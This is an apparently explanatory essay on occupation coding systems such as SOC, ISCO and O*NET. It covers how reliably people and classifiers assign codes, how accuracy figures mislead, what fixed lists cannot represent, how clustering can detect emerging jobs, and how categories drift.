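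The difference matters more when a company uses the codes for something else. A careers website might suggest jobs from the same major group as a person's last one. It would suggest receptionist or bill collector jobs to a former emergency call-taker and leave out jobs in police and fire services. The committee can fairly say it never meant the groups to be used that way, but the website's designers don't have that defence, because they chose to treat the groups as a measure of which jobs are alike.

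Ratings carry a greater risk than codes. A program trained on the 1965 DOT would learn to rate foster mothers' work among the simplest in the country. It would score well on held-out examples from the same book, because the same analysts made the same mistake in those. More data from that source would not help. To find the error, someone would have to compare the ratings with what foster mothers do.

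A missing category is even harder to notice. A program limited to the SOC's codes will always put direct support professionals under another heading, so its output will not show that they exist. People who label data for AI systems have no category either.

Some of these labels may soon change. If the 2028 edition moves emergency call-takers to protective service, programs trained on the 2018 codes will misclassify them once agencies adopt the new list, even if the job hasn't changed.

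## What "correct" means when the answer is an occupation code

In the ground truth for an occupation-coding program, a code is correct if a trained coder following the list's index and coding rules would assign it. When trained coders would assign different codes to the same job, more than one code is correct by this definition, and whoever prepares the data has to pick one.

Langezaal and colleagues, who built the OPERAG program, say the only job descriptions with an undisputed code are the examples printed in a list's own index. Someone has to decide the code for every other description. *Occupational exposure to carcinogenic substances in night versus day shift jobs*, a health study that used Canada's list, describes a careful way of doing this. Eight trained coders coded 16,250 job records between 2022 and 2025. They flagged any record they were unsure about, and at least two of them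 independently coded about 10% of the records. They settled doubtful and conflicting cases by consensus at regular meetings. Outside that 10%, a mistake that a coder felt sure about would have stayed in the data as the correct answer.

### Reliability and validity

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) use a distinction from the social sciences between a construct, which researchers want to measure but can't observe directly, and the procedure that produces the measurements. For example, socioeconomic status is a construct, and using a person's income to stand for it is one rather crude procedure. With occupation codes, the construct is the kind of work someone does. The procedure is to ask for a job title and a few words about duties, read the answer, and apply the index and rules.

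A procedure is reliable if similar inputs give similar results, and valid if the results capture what it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach focus on whether a procedure gives the same result at different times. They leave out agreement between raters, which they consider less relevant to quantitative methods. Anyone studying occupation codes has to include it, because the codes are usually assigned by a person reading a short answer.

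A coding procedure can be reliable without being valid. If a survey office told its coders to put everyone who answers "manager" under Directors and Chief Executives (code 1210 in ISCO-88, the 1988 international list), the coders would agree every time but misclassify most people who run a shop.

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and describe several kinds of evidence for it, including agreement with other measurements of the same construct. They warn that such agreement can give a false sense of security if nobody has properly checked the other measurements. Most of the evidence about machine coders is of this kind, since it consists of agreement with the labels that people chose.

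### How often trained coders agree

For *Multilingual hierarchical classification of job advertisements for job vacancy statistics*, Beręsewicz, Wydmuch and colleagues (2024) hired three experts from Polish public employment offices. Each coded more than 3,000 adverts alone, and all three coded a shared set, 98 of which were usable for comparison. For *OPERAS decision support system versus manual job coding*, Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues (2025) had five experienced French coders work on job descriptions from a national health study. Two other health studies report agreement between their coders. *Methods and feasibility of collecting occupational data* covers 20,427 jobs held by people in a large American study of stroke. In *Midlife occupational cognitive requirements protect cognitive function in old age*, two raters coded the longest-held jobs of older people to O*NET.

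The French figures are in Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If two coders agree on a share *p* of cases and would agree on a share *e* by chance, kappa is (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*). For example, if they agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 20% by chance, kappa is 0.75. With hundreds of codes, chance agreement is small, so kappa is close to the plain percentage.

| Study | List | Measure | Broadest level reported | Most detailed level |
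|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beręsewicz and colleagues | Polish list based on ISCO | All three experts agree | 80% (1 digit) | 59% (6 digits) |
| *Midlife occupational cognitive requirements protect cognitive function in old age* | O*NET | Two raters agree | 86% (major group) | 66% (specific occupation) |
| *Methods and feasibility of collecting occupational data* | US Census codes | Raters agree | 78% (2 digits) | 74% (4 digits) |
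| Langezaal and colleagues (French coders) | French national list | Kappa, by pair of coders | 0.80–0.85 (level 1) | 0.56–0.61 (level 4) |

*Occupation Coding of Job Titles* summarises an older review by 't Mannetje and Kromhout, which found agreement between coders of 75% to 97% at one digit and 44% to 89% at four or five. The ranges are wide, presumably because the studies differed in their lists, their coders' training and the amount of text people had written. The same coder may also give the same description a different code in a later session.

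Coders seem to notice few of the cases on which they differ. The Polish experts marked only 59 of about 10,000 adverts as fitting more than one code, yet on the shared set they agreed on a six-digit code only about 59% of the time. After they saw the results and reviewed their choices, agreement rose to 69%. The shared set was small, so these percentages are rough, but the change suggests that some disagreements were slips and the rest were differences of judgement.

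Part of the fall in agreement at finer levels is arithmetic. Two coders who agree on all six digits must agree on the first, so the percentage can only stay level or drop as digits are added. The rest arises because detailed categories are harder to tell apart. A few words are usually enough to separate broad groups such as nursing and welding, but detailed categories often depend on facts that people don't mention, such as the size of their company. The difficulty also varies within one list. In the French list, the neighbouring codes for psychiatric nurses and nursery nurses are easy to tell apart, while those for surveyors and quantity surveyors are harder.

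### A bookkeeper with two codes

Suppose someone at a small import company gives the job title "bookkeeper" and describes the duties as "enter invoices and payments, help with year-end accounts". In ISCO-88, this job could be coded as Bookkeepers (3433) or Accounting and Bookkeeping Clerks (4121). The index lists very similar tasks for both and separates them by the skill required. The first is grouped with technicians and associate professionals, the second with clerks.

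One coder could choose 3433 because the title matches and helping with year-end accounts takes more knowledge than entering figures. Another could choose 4121 because the person listed routine duties first, the answer mentions no training, and a small importer probably pays an outside accountant for the difficult work. Coders sometimes look at a person's earlier jobs for evidence of skill, but if the file doesn't contain them, both codes are defensible.

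When an answer lacks detail, coders can usually stop at a broader level and write zeros for the remaining digits. That doesn't help here, because the two codes differ in the first digit. ISCO's first digit mostly reflects skill level, so a small doubt about skill can produce a disagreement at every level of the list.

### How programs assign codes

The simplest programs look words up. The one in *Occupation Coding of Job Titles* runs seven kinds of search in turn to match a job title to Canada's list, allowing for misspellings and stray punctuation. CASCOT, a British program, also compares the answer with stored text. Lookup needs no training data, but it struggles when people describe a job in words that the index doesn't contain. In *Measurement error in occupational coding*, Belloni, Brugiavini and colleagues used CASCOT to recode the Dutch answers to a European survey. Its codes differed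 from the survey's existing ones for 33.7% of last jobs, even at the first digit, and for 40% of current jobs. The comparison can't show which set of codes was better.

Supervised classifiers learn from descriptions that people have already coded. The Polish classifier is a pre-trained language model refined on coded adverts, including a sample from 822,000 that employment office staff had mostly coded by hand. One version estimates the probability of each first digit, then of each second digit given the first, and so on through the list's five levels, and multiplies the results. If the five probabilities for a programmer's code were 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, the estimated probability would be 90% for the broad group but only about 41% for the exact occupation. Using the list's structure improved accuracy by one to two percentage points.

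Rare occupations are a problem for this approach. The Polish list has 2,911 detailed categories, and almost a third had fewer than ten examples in the data. Only about 250 had more than a hundred.

Langezaal and colleagues report accuracies of 46% to 79% for such tools at the most detailed level, but the 79% is for industries, and the best figure for occupations is 74%. Researchers usually get these figures by testing a tool on data held back from the same dataset as its training data. When others tried three existing tools on data from elsewhere, accuracy fell to between 17% and 26%. A classifier learns the habits of the people who coded its training data along with the list, and other coders may have different habits.

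### What language models know of the list

A language model can sometimes produce the right code from memory. Achananuparp and Lim (2025), in *A Multi-Stage Framework with Taxonomy-Guided Reasoning for Occupation Classification*, tested how accurately seven models could reproduce entries from the 2019 O*NET-SOC list. In October 2024 they gave each model an occupation title and asked for the eight-digit code, or gave the code and asked for the title. Only an exact match counted. In other versions they supplied half the answer as a hint or offered five options.

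| Model | Full code from title | Title from full code | Two-digit group from title |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 86% | 98% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67% | 56% | 92% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55% | 29% | 89% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 38% | 17% | 67% |
| Mistral Small | 22% | 0.4% | 74% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10% | 0.2% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 8% | 1% | 25% |

Developers have since replaced all of these models with much stronger ones, so the low scores are weak evidence of how current systems perform. It is more useful to know that most models identified an occupation's broad group far more often than its exact code. A wrong code in the right format also looks as official as a correct one.

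Giving a model the list largely solves this problem. Achananuparp and Lim propose a method in which the model first guesses an occupation and explains the guess. A search then finds the ten most similar entries in O*NET, and the model ranks them. On 11,920 résumé entries, each with only a job title and a company name, Mistral Small chose the right code 4% of the time from memory and 77% of the time with the full method. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 49% to 81%.

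These percentages depend on unusual labels. The researchers had no codes they trusted for the résumé entries, so they had GPT-4o choose the best code from everything the competing methods had proposed, and took the majority of three runs. On 100 entries, GPT-4o's choices matched 82% of those made by one person who knew the list fairly well. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models used as judges, and its questions about validity and reliability also apply here. Using three runs helps with reliability, but the only evidence for validity is the comparison with one person on 100 entries. If the 82% held for the whole set, a method that matched GPT-4o 81% of the time could match the person anywhere from 63% to 99% of the time.

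### OPERAG against human coders

OPERAG also retrieves candidates before choosing, but Langezaal and colleagues scored it against codes that people had assigned. It narrows the ISCO-88 index to 30 entries, then to five, and then picks one. It repeats the last two steps five times and takes the most common answer. The coders' code was among the 30 entries for 87.8% of descriptions, among the five for 69.4%, and the final choice for 42.6%. The final choice matched the coders' first three digits for 55.8% of descriptions, the first two for 64.7% and the first for 70.7%. Three older tools matched all four digits for between 17.7% and 26.0% of the same data, but they read only job titles, while OPERAG also read people's tasks, employers and employers' products.

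Langezaal and colleagues describe OPERAG as approaching human performance, because the human coders agreed with each other on only 51% to 56% of these jobs. But that range measures agreement between two study centres that coded each job separately, while OPERAG was scored against final labels, which a third coder produced by settling the centres' differences. If the third coder always picked one of the two codes and favoured neither centre, each centre would match the final labels about three-quarters of the time. That comparison gives the centres an advantage, because their own codes helped determine the labels. A fairer test would compare OPERAG's codes with one centre's and use the agreement between the two centres as the benchmark.

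Some of OPERAG's errors look like differences in coding convention. When coders had chosen Bookkeepers, OPERAG agreed 2.3% of the time and chose Accounting and Bookkeeping Clerks 55.5% of the time. It matched the coders on only 2.3% of directors and chief executives, often choosing a code for managers of smaller businesses. ISCO-88 separates the two by company size, which the descriptions rarely gave. The coders may have looked up the companies, or may have had a rule for jobs described only as "manager". They also gave many farmers 6110, a code that stops at the third level, while OPERAG tended to choose the more detailed 6111.

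The labels had also been through several conversions. People had described their jobs in Chinese, and coders had classified them using a Taiwanese list. Experts then converted the codes to ISCO-88 and translated the answers into English, the only version OPERAG received.

### The résumé study

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Career Mobility Analysis* compared its own method, FewSOC, with codes from Lightcast, the company that supplied the résumé data. FewSOC prompts GPT-3.5 Turbo with 17 worked examples and the employer's name beside each job title. If the model returns a code that isn't in the 2019 list, FewSOC tries crosswalks from older editions and then looks for the occupation whose title shares the most words.

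The researchers used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to recruit 27 people who had passed a short test on occupations. Three of them rated each code from 1 (totally inaccurate) to 4 (totally accurate), spending about ten seconds on each task. The researchers averaged the ratings, giving more weight to the more accurate raters, and counted a code as correct if the average was 3 or more. By that standard, 72% of FewSOC's codes were correct, compared with 65% of Lightcast's.

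The instructions defined a 3 as a related role with similar skills at the same level of seniority. A code rated 3 could therefore count as correct even if a trained coder would have chosen a neighbouring one. The raters agreed very little. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.093, but it was 0.52 for the clear cases, rated 1 or 4.

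Noisy ratings can still show which of two methods is better on average, because random errors tend to cancel over thousands of entries. Two other checks support the averages. One of the researchers had coded 1,240 entries by hand and found Lightcast's codes about 63% accurate. Measured against GPT-4o's labels, Lightcast's accuracy was almost the same, and FewSOC's was again 72%. But the crowd's verdict on any one job is weak evidence, and the three checks share researchers and data, so they are not fully independent.

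In October 2025 the researchers ran the same prompt on newer small models. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 74% and GPT-4.1 Mini 61%, below the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers again scored the answers against labels that GPT-4o had chosen from codes earlier methods had proposed, so a newer model would have lost marks for finding a better code that wasn't among them.

### Reading an accuracy figure

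An accuracy of 72% means a program's codes matched the labels in 72% of the cases tested. It does not show how often the program described the work correctly, or whether the program or the label was right in the other 28%. A score well above the rate at which trained coders agree with each other may mean the program has learned one team's way of settling doubtful cases. That could be what the team wants, but another team may find the program much less accurate.

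The figure may also leave out the hard cases. Beręsewicz and colleagues mention a British program that was 91% accurate on job adverts, compared with 76% for people coding a sample by hand, but the 91% covered only the 34% of adverts that the program could label with confidence. Leaving difficult adverts to people is sensible, and Langezaal and colleagues estimate that accepting only codes with a 95% chance of being right would still save coders between 20% and 56% of their work. Language models are less suited to this because their own confidence estimates are unreliable unless someone checks them against expert codes.

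A single average can hide the occupations where a program fails. OPERAG got none of the jobs right for 55 rare codes. Some mistakes also matter more than others. Langezaal and colleagues ran OPERAG's codes and the coders' codes through a hazard table that health researchers use, and the results matched for 90% to 99% of jobs, depending on the hazard. Many different codes lead to the same result, usually "not exposed". For aromatic solvents the match was 89.9%, but a program that called everyone unexposed would have scored 76%. OPERAG's codes missed more than a quarter of the 8,635 jobs that the coders' codes marked as exposed.

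### Whether agreed conventions are enough

A statistician could accept all of this and still think that the search for the true code is a distraction. Official statistics describe groups, and a useful trend needs similar jobs to receive the same code every year. If a rule sends every doubtful bookkeeper to 4121, the count of clerks will be slightly high in every edition, but changes in it will still be informative. On this view, a code is correct if it follows the convention, and coders need better shared rules more than a deeper account of work.

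In *How Standardized is Occupational Coding*, Massing, Wasmer and colleagues compared the codes that different German agencies gave to the same survey answers and found a kappa of only about 0.5 at four digits. But when they converted the codes into social status scores, reliability was between 0.82 and 0.90. Coders who disagree often choose neighbouring occupations with similar status, so the disagreement probably matters little to a sociologist studying class.

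But the argument depends on everyone using the same convention, and the German agencies sometimes differed systematically, as do countries. Tijdens and Kaandorp (2018), in *Validating occupational coding indexes for use in multi-country surveys*, translated job titles from 20 coding indexes into English and compared the codes for titles that appeared more than once. Only 64% of those titles had the same four-digit ISCO-08 code everywhere, and 80% had the same first digit. "Art historian" had one code in Austria, Latvia and Poland, a second in Estonia and Slovenia, and a third in the Netherlands. Some mismatches may be translation errors. The others would make countries look different when only their indexes differ, and larger samples would not remove the effect.

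Conventions are also less helpful for following individuals. If two coders who agree 74% of the time coded the same people's jobs in successive years, one coder each year, about one person in four would seem to have changed occupation even if no one's job had changed. Running one program over every year's answers would remove that error, but the program would still react to wording. The résumé study assigns each job the average wage of its occupation and counts a person as moving up if that wage is higher in the fifth year than in the first. A clerk whose new employer calls the same work "bookkeeper" could receive a different code, and would count as moving up if that code had a higher average wage.

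## What a fixed list cannot represent

Suppose an economist wants to know how many job adverts are for prompt engineers, who write and test the instructions that companies give to language models. The SOC has no separate code for them. Even if a program gave every advert the code that a careful team of coders would agree on, the economist couldn't get the number from the results, because prompt engineers would share a code with people who do other work.

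The general argument has three premises:

1. The system may answer only with a code on the list.
2. Some kinds of work have no code of their own and share one with different work.
3. Developers train and score the system on the code alone.

The conclusion is that the system's output contains no distinction between kinds of work that share a code, however capable the system is.

The first two premises are enough to prove this. Call the coding program *f*. If it gives adverts *a* and *b* the same code, then *f(a)* = *f(b)*, so *g(f(a))* = *g(f(b))* for any later calculation *g*. No such calculation can recover the difference between the adverts from their codes. The third premise is a reason to doubt that the difference is still present inside the system, where a developer might otherwise look for it.

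### A thousand correctly coded adverts

A correct code can leave out a lot about the jobs it covers. Suppose a program correctly assigns 1,000 adverts to Computer Occupations, All Other (15-1299), of which 400 are for systems architects, 300 for blockchain engineers and 300 for prompt engineers.

Information theory measures the loss in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If *p* is the share of adverts of one kind, the average loss per advert is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the three kinds:

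0.4 × 1.32 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 ≈ 1.57 bits

Although the program's accuracy would be 100%, someone guessing the kind of work from the code alone would do best to say "systems architect" every time, and would be right for 400 adverts out of 1,000.

The loss depends on the mix of adverts. If 980 were for systems architects and ten for each of the other kinds, it would fall to 0.16 bits, although the code would hide the prompt engineers just as completely. The loss also depends on which finer list the codes are compared with, because it counts only the distinctions that list makes. Dividing the architects into network architects and cloud architects would raise the loss even though the adverts stayed the same.

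In this example, O*NET's two extra digits would eliminate the loss. O*NET has separate codes for systems architects and blockchain engineers, which leaves only prompt engineers in the remainder, though real remainders are more mixed.

A classification is also meant to leave things out. According to *AI is rewriting the rules of job titles* (Grainger, 2026), the advertising company WPP had 55,000 job titles for about 100,000 employees. After an AI-assisted project to find out what its staff did each day, it replaced those titles with 600 broad roles that cover 85% of the workforce. Staffing is hard to plan with about one title for every two people, so losing most of those distinctions probably helped.

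The loss matters only to someone who needs the missing distinction. A college deciding whether to offer a course in prompt engineering needs it, but a health researcher looking up exposure to welding fumes can treat all 1,000 workers in the example alike. WPP also chose its 600 roles for its own purposes, whereas most people who use SOC codes had no say in how the committee defined the occupations.

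### What is in "All Other"

The real *Computer Occupations, All Other* category had 472,000 employees in 2024, nearly twice the number of data scientists, and a median wage of $116,580 in 2025, according to its O*NET page. The page also projects much faster growth than average up to 2034. The employment figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose codes stop at six digits, so it presumably includes the occupations that O*NET lists separately.

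Unlike the category as a whole, those occupations have O*NET profiles. The *Computer Systems Engineers/Architects* page lists rated tasks and a sample of job titles, including infrastructure engineer and web architect. A program that assigns eight-digit codes can therefore connect an advert for a solutions architect with a set of tasks. If it correctly puts an advert for a prompt engineer in the remainder, there are no tasks to connect it with.

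In June 2026, Rawat searched O*NET for "prompt engineer" (*Noise Is Signal*, 2026). The first of the 20 results was a catch-all category for entertainers and sports performers, and the others included aerospace engineers and civil engineers. The closest match for "AI safety researcher" was Computer and Information Research Scientists, but the results also included animal breeders and proofreaders.

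Keyword searches are poor evidence about a classification because they match words and ignore the coding rules. A trained coder would never choose the entertainers, but might well choose the research scientists for someone who studies the safety of AI systems, since that person does research in computer science. Coding therefore loses information about the two roles in different ways. The prompt engineer probably goes into a category with no description, while the safety researcher goes into a reasonable one that also covers researchers in other areas of computing.

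### Whether prompt engineering is an occupation

Saying that some work has no code of its own assumes that people can agree on what counts as a separate kind of work. Such agreement can be hard to reach, as it is for prompt engineering.

Vu and Oppenlaender (2025), in *Prompt Engineer*, collected adverts from LinkedIn on one day in April 2025, searching 60 countries for five exact job titles: prompt engineer, data engineer, data analyst, machine learning engineer and data scientist. Of the roughly 20,650 adverts left after removing duplicates, 72 (under 0.5%) were for prompt engineers. Prompt engineers' share of all adverts must be far smaller, since the sample contained only those five roles.

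Vu and Oppenlaender used a language model to extract the skills in each job advert and grouped similar ones. For prompt engineers, the main skills were AI knowledge (22.8%), communication (21.9%), prompt design (18.7%) and creative problem-solving (15.8%). This mix differed significantly from the skills wanted in established roles such as data scientist. They decided against matching adverts to ESCO's official skills because ESCO did not include the new ones. If they had used its closed list, they would probably have found that prompt engineers needed much the same skills as other workers.

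A distinct set of skills is the kind of evidence the SOC committee asks for, but 72 adverts are very few, and the role may not have lasted. A month later, Fore (2025) reported in *This six-figure role was predicted to be the next big thing* that prompt engineering had turned from a job title into a skill that workers in general needed. TechSpot quotes Allison Shrivastava, an economist at the research arm of the job site Indeed, who saw employers adding the work to roles such as machine learning engineer. In Fields (2026), the computer scientist Jules White calls the pure title rare but says many people do the work under other titles, including data scientist and data analyst.

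If White and Shrivastava are right, a code for prompt engineers would have counted a few specialists and missed most of the people who write prompts. It would be better to add new task statements to existing occupations, since work can change within an occupation without requiring a new one. The closed-list argument still applies, because a data analyst who now spends half the week on prompts has the same code as one who never writes any. But prompt engineering is weaker evidence of a missing occupation than the job adverts of 2023 and 2024 may have suggested.

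### What a model can describe but not output

A current language model can write a good paragraph about what prompt engineers do, but if asked for an SOC code, it can answer only with 15-1299 or another number on the list. The list restricts the model's output, so we can't infer from the code what is in its inner representation, the numbers it computes between reading the advert and answering. A program that only looked up job titles in an index could not describe the job at all.

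Developers can often get more from a system than the final code, such as a probability for each occupation, and some systems already produce this. Suppose a classifier gives two adverts a 60% chance of being Computer Occupations, All Other. It gives the first a 30% chance of being software developers and the second a 30% chance of being technical writers. Both adverts get the same final code, but anyone who saved the probabilities could tell them apart, because they suggest that the second job involves more writing.

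Free text holds even more. The explanations that models wrote in Achananuparp and Lim's method might describe a job quite precisely, and the flags in the résumé study marked entries that contained several roles. Neither kind of output is part of the list, so it doesn't affect a score based on the codes.

The first premise is therefore true of many systems because their developers chose to keep only the code. This choice is practical because statisticians can add up codes. Explanations are harder to count because two of them may describe the same job in different words, and the list was meant to spare people from having to decide whether the work is the same.

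### What training on broad codes does to a model

Developers who want finer distinctions later may hope to find them inside a model trained on the official codes. Such training gives the model no direct reason to keep them. Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, show this by splitting the usual training penalty, cross-entropy loss, into two parts:

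loss on fine labels = loss on broad labels + loss within each broad class

The loss on one example is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right answer. If an advert is for a prompt engineer, the model might give 0.5 to prompt engineer and 0.4 to blockchain engineer. Both belong to 15-1299, so the code gets 0.9 and the broad loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. The fine loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, and the difference of 0.59 is the penalty for confusion within the code. If the model had swapped the two probabilities, the fine loss would have risen to 0.92 but the broad loss would have stayed at 0.11, so training only on the code would not penalise the mistake.

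Adding finer labels does not reliably improve the codes either. Pirovano and colleagues trained small networks, mostly on images, and tested them on two broad classes. Training on finer labels tended to help when there was little data for the size of the network, but tended to hurt when the finer distinctions were unrelated to the broad ones, such as cats versus dogs when the task is to separate animals from vehicles. A developer who cares only about SOC accuracy may therefore have no reason to pay for finer labels.

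Training could also erase distinctions that the model had already picked up. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 networks of three designs on seven standard image datasets, and continued long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images. As training went on, the last-layer activations, the numbers from which a network picks its answer, moved towards a single average for all images with the same label. Papyan and colleagues call this pattern neural collapse.

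The averages for different labels also moved to equal distances from each other. A network that collapsed in this way on occupation codes would store nearly the same numbers for every advert coded 15-1299 and place nurses as far from doctors as from welders.

Occupation data may not allow complete neural collapse. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), which looks for this pattern in language models, lists conditions that include having at most one more label than there are values in the last layer. Many small language models have 768 values there, too few to space the SOC's 867 detailed occupations equally far apart. Another condition is training past the point of zero error, which no classifier can reach on short survey answers if two coders gave the same words different codes.

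A network's representations can keep finer distinctions than its training labels, even when they appear to have collapsed. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, took images in ten classes, such as airplanes and dogs, and merged the classes into five pairs. They trained a network on the five labels until its representations had collapsed into five clusters, but each cluster contained two smaller ones. They split every cluster in two without using the original labels, trained a simple classifier on the result, and recovered the ten original classes with more than 93% accuracy on new images. The finer structure was still there after 1,000 passes through the data.

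This is encouraging for the prompt engineers, but Yang and colleagues knew how many classes each label contained, which nobody knows for a residual category. The effect didn't appear in one of the three network designs they tried, and it was weaker when the merged classes were alike. In a test on 20 natural groups of five classes, the network kept buses apart from bicycles but confused bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters.

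If the same holds for text, a classifier may preserve the differences between jobs in an "All Other" category better than those between jobs within an ordinary occupation. Jobs in an "All Other" category are often unlike each other, as airplanes and dogs are, while two kinds of software developer are similar, like crabs and lobsters. Nobody appears to have tested this on occupation codes, and most occupation classifiers start from a language model that has already learned a great deal from other text, unlike a network trained from scratch on labelled images.

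Other training methods seem to destroy more of the distinctions within a label. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) used supervised contrastive learning, which pulls examples with the same label together and pushes the rest apart. It trained a network on 20 broad labels and checked how well the representations separated the 100 classes inside them. Accuracy on the 100 classes rose early in training and then fell. Stopping early would keep distinctions that longer training would remove.

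*Perfectly Balanced* (2022) calls this kind of check coarse-to-fine transfer and adds a term to the training objective to keep examples with the same label spread out. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) found that a moderate spread within classes worked best for reusing a network on a new task. The gain was tiny in object detection, where the best setting scored 53.27 and the two ends of the range scored 53.21 and 51.47. The same check would be easy to run on occupations by training a model on six-digit SOC codes and testing how well its representations separate blockchain engineers from systems architects, using O*NET's eight-digit codes as the correct labels.

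### Letting a system answer "none of these"

Developers can also change the permitted answers. In open-set recognition, a system must sort cases that belong to known categories and reject the rest. Abstention is broader, since a system may decline to answer for any reason, including doubt between two good candidates. Langezaal and colleagues suggest a form of abstention in which a program's doubtful cases are left to human coders.

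The two reasons for declining call for different responses. When a bookkeeper's description fits two codes, the solution is a better description or a rule for choosing between them. A prompt engineer's description may be excellent and still fit no specific category, so asking for more detail would not help.

Ordinary probabilities don't separate these cases well, because classifiers usually calculate them with the softmax function, which forces them to add up to one across the list. If a classifier with only three codes gives an advert raw scores of 4, 1 and 1, the first code gets a probability of 91%. A second advert with raw scores of −3, −6 and −6 might match all three codes badly, but its first code also gets 91%, because only the differences between the scores count.

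Open-set methods therefore use other evidence, such as the raw scores or the distance between a new case and the average of each known category. The distance method rejects a case if even the nearest average is too far away. With a language model, a developer can add "none of these" to the options. Each method needs a cut-off or a check on how often the system rejects cases, but developers have no examples of the unknown work to set it with. Instead, they usually remove some known categories from the training data and test whether the system rejects them, though these may be easier to spot than work that is really new.

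Scoring is another obstacle. Plain accuracy gives a point for a right code and nothing for a wrong code or a blank, so a system gains by always guessing. If a wrong code loses *k* points and a blank loses none, the system should answer only when its chance of being right is above *k*/(1 + *k*), which is 75% when *k* = 3. The résumé study's prompt allows a random guess, which suits scoring that has no penalty for wrong codes.

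"None of these" is also never the correct SOC answer for someone in paid work, because the residual "All Other" categories give every worker a place. It would count as an error on a benchmark built from official codes. The "All Other" categories may not catch new kinds of work, because a classifier learns them from past examples, which the new work needn't resemble. The system may instead put the new work under whichever ordinary occupation uses the most similar words.

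Even if a system rejects cases well, the rejected cases are just another residual category unless someone looks through them for patterns.

### Finding new work among discarded adverts

Rawat collected 84,988 English-language job adverts from the last quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2024 and analysed each quarter separately. A language model turned each description into a list of numbers, and a clustering program put adverts with similar numbers into groups of at least 30, without using the SOC. The program labelled about 14% of adverts as noise because they fell in no dense group. Researchers normally discard such adverts.

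Rawat reran the program on the noise alone, this time accepting groups of five or more, and found 412. He counted a group as having emerged if a stable cluster with mostly the same content appeared in a later quarter. This happened for 87 of them, or 21%.

To find promising groups, he gave each one a score with six parts: how alike its adverts are, how new their skills are, how far the group lies from existing clusters, whether O*NET lacks a match, how steadily the group is growing, and whether adverts on different job sites list the same skills. With weights fitted to the earlier quarters, the score reached an F1 of 0.74 at predicting clusters two quarters ahead. F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of real cases found, and runs from 0 to 1. The best competing method reached 0.58. A standard measure of how unusual each advert is did no better than chance, presumably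 because a badly written advert can be as unusual as one for a new occupation.

Rawat also asked people to judge 120 of the groups. They considered 77% of those scoring above 0.75 to be coherent emerging occupations. This percentage measures agreement with the judges, not the share of groups that later formed clusters, which about 19% of high-scoring groups never did. The 0.75 cut-off found only 68% of the groups the judges accepted. Raising it to 0.80 increased precision from 77% to 82% but lowered the share found to 51%.

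| Group, third quarter of 2024 | Adverts | Score (equal weights) | Later a stable cluster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt engineer | 118 | 0.824 | Yes |
| AI safety and alignment | 87 | 0.777 | Yes |
| Foundation model engineer | 94 | 0.775 | Yes |
| Agent systems engineer | 63 | 0.763 | Yes |
| LLM operations | 51 | 0.625 | Partly, within another role |
| AI tutor | 44 | 0.610 | No |
| AI content moderator | 38 | 0.481 | No |

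There were three main kinds of high-scoring failures. Five groups came from a single employer's system of titles, such as "AI Solutions Architect" at one large cloud company. Three were short bursts of casual work. Two used new vocabulary for old duties, and a closer comparison of their skills matched them to existing machine learning jobs. Searching for new words can therefore mistake existing occupations for new ones.

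Whether a role was missing from O*NET was almost useless as a predictor. Dropping that part of the score lowered the F1 from 0.74 to 0.73. Rawat explains that any technology job in the residual category "Computer Occupations, All Other" counts as missing, even if it partly matches an existing code. The jobs counted as missing therefore include many false gaps as well as real ones.

Rawat explains the successes by arguing that new occupations start out too small to form a cluster. His figures fit this only partly. By late 2024 the four successful groups each had at least 63 adverts, more than twice the minimum for a cluster, so something besides small numbers was keeping them in the noise. He also checked the method on three roles that had since become established, and each scored highly two or three quarters before it formed a cluster. But one of them was data engineer, a job that companies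 were advertising well before 2022, so its time in the noise probably reflects which adverts he had collected more than the work being new. The collection also nearly doubled over the period while the minimum stayed at 30, which would have helped some groups become clusters without any real growth.

The method is still useful for deciding which adverts people should read first. Rawat offers it for that purpose to the people who maintain occupation lists, and he rules out its use in hiring. The method can't show that a role will last. His highest-scoring group, prompt engineer, formed a stable cluster by early 2025, only months before Fore called the title obsolete. A committee that had created a code on that evidence would have had to keep the code until its next revision.

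## How a list and the work it describes drift apart

A code for prompt engineers might have gone out of date quickly. Codes for older occupations can also go out of date, but more slowly. A coder gives a job the right code, but the work changes while the record stays the same, and some years later the code is misleading. This can also happen when the work stays the same, because the committee revises the list and the old codes remain in the data.

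Drift is a growing gap between the work people do and the categories that describe it, or between that work and a system trained on those categories. Anyone trying to correct it needs to know whether the mix of jobs, the work done under a code, or the list itself has changed.

### Three kinds of drift

Let *x* be a description of a job, such as an advert or a survey answer, and let *y* be its code. *P(x)* is the probability of finding a given description among all jobs. *P(x|y)* is the probability of finding it among jobs with the code *y*. If *P(y)* is the share of jobs with each code, then:

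P(x) = the sum, over all codes, of P(y) × P(x|y)

**The mix of jobs changes** when some occupations grow and others shrink. This changes the shares *P(y)*, and therefore *P(x)*, even if the work under each code stays the same. Suppose a program codes 90% of nurses correctly but only 50% of software developers. Its accuracy is 82% on a sample of 80 nurses and 20 developers, but 70% on a sample of 50 nurses and 50 developers, even though it is no worse at either occupation.

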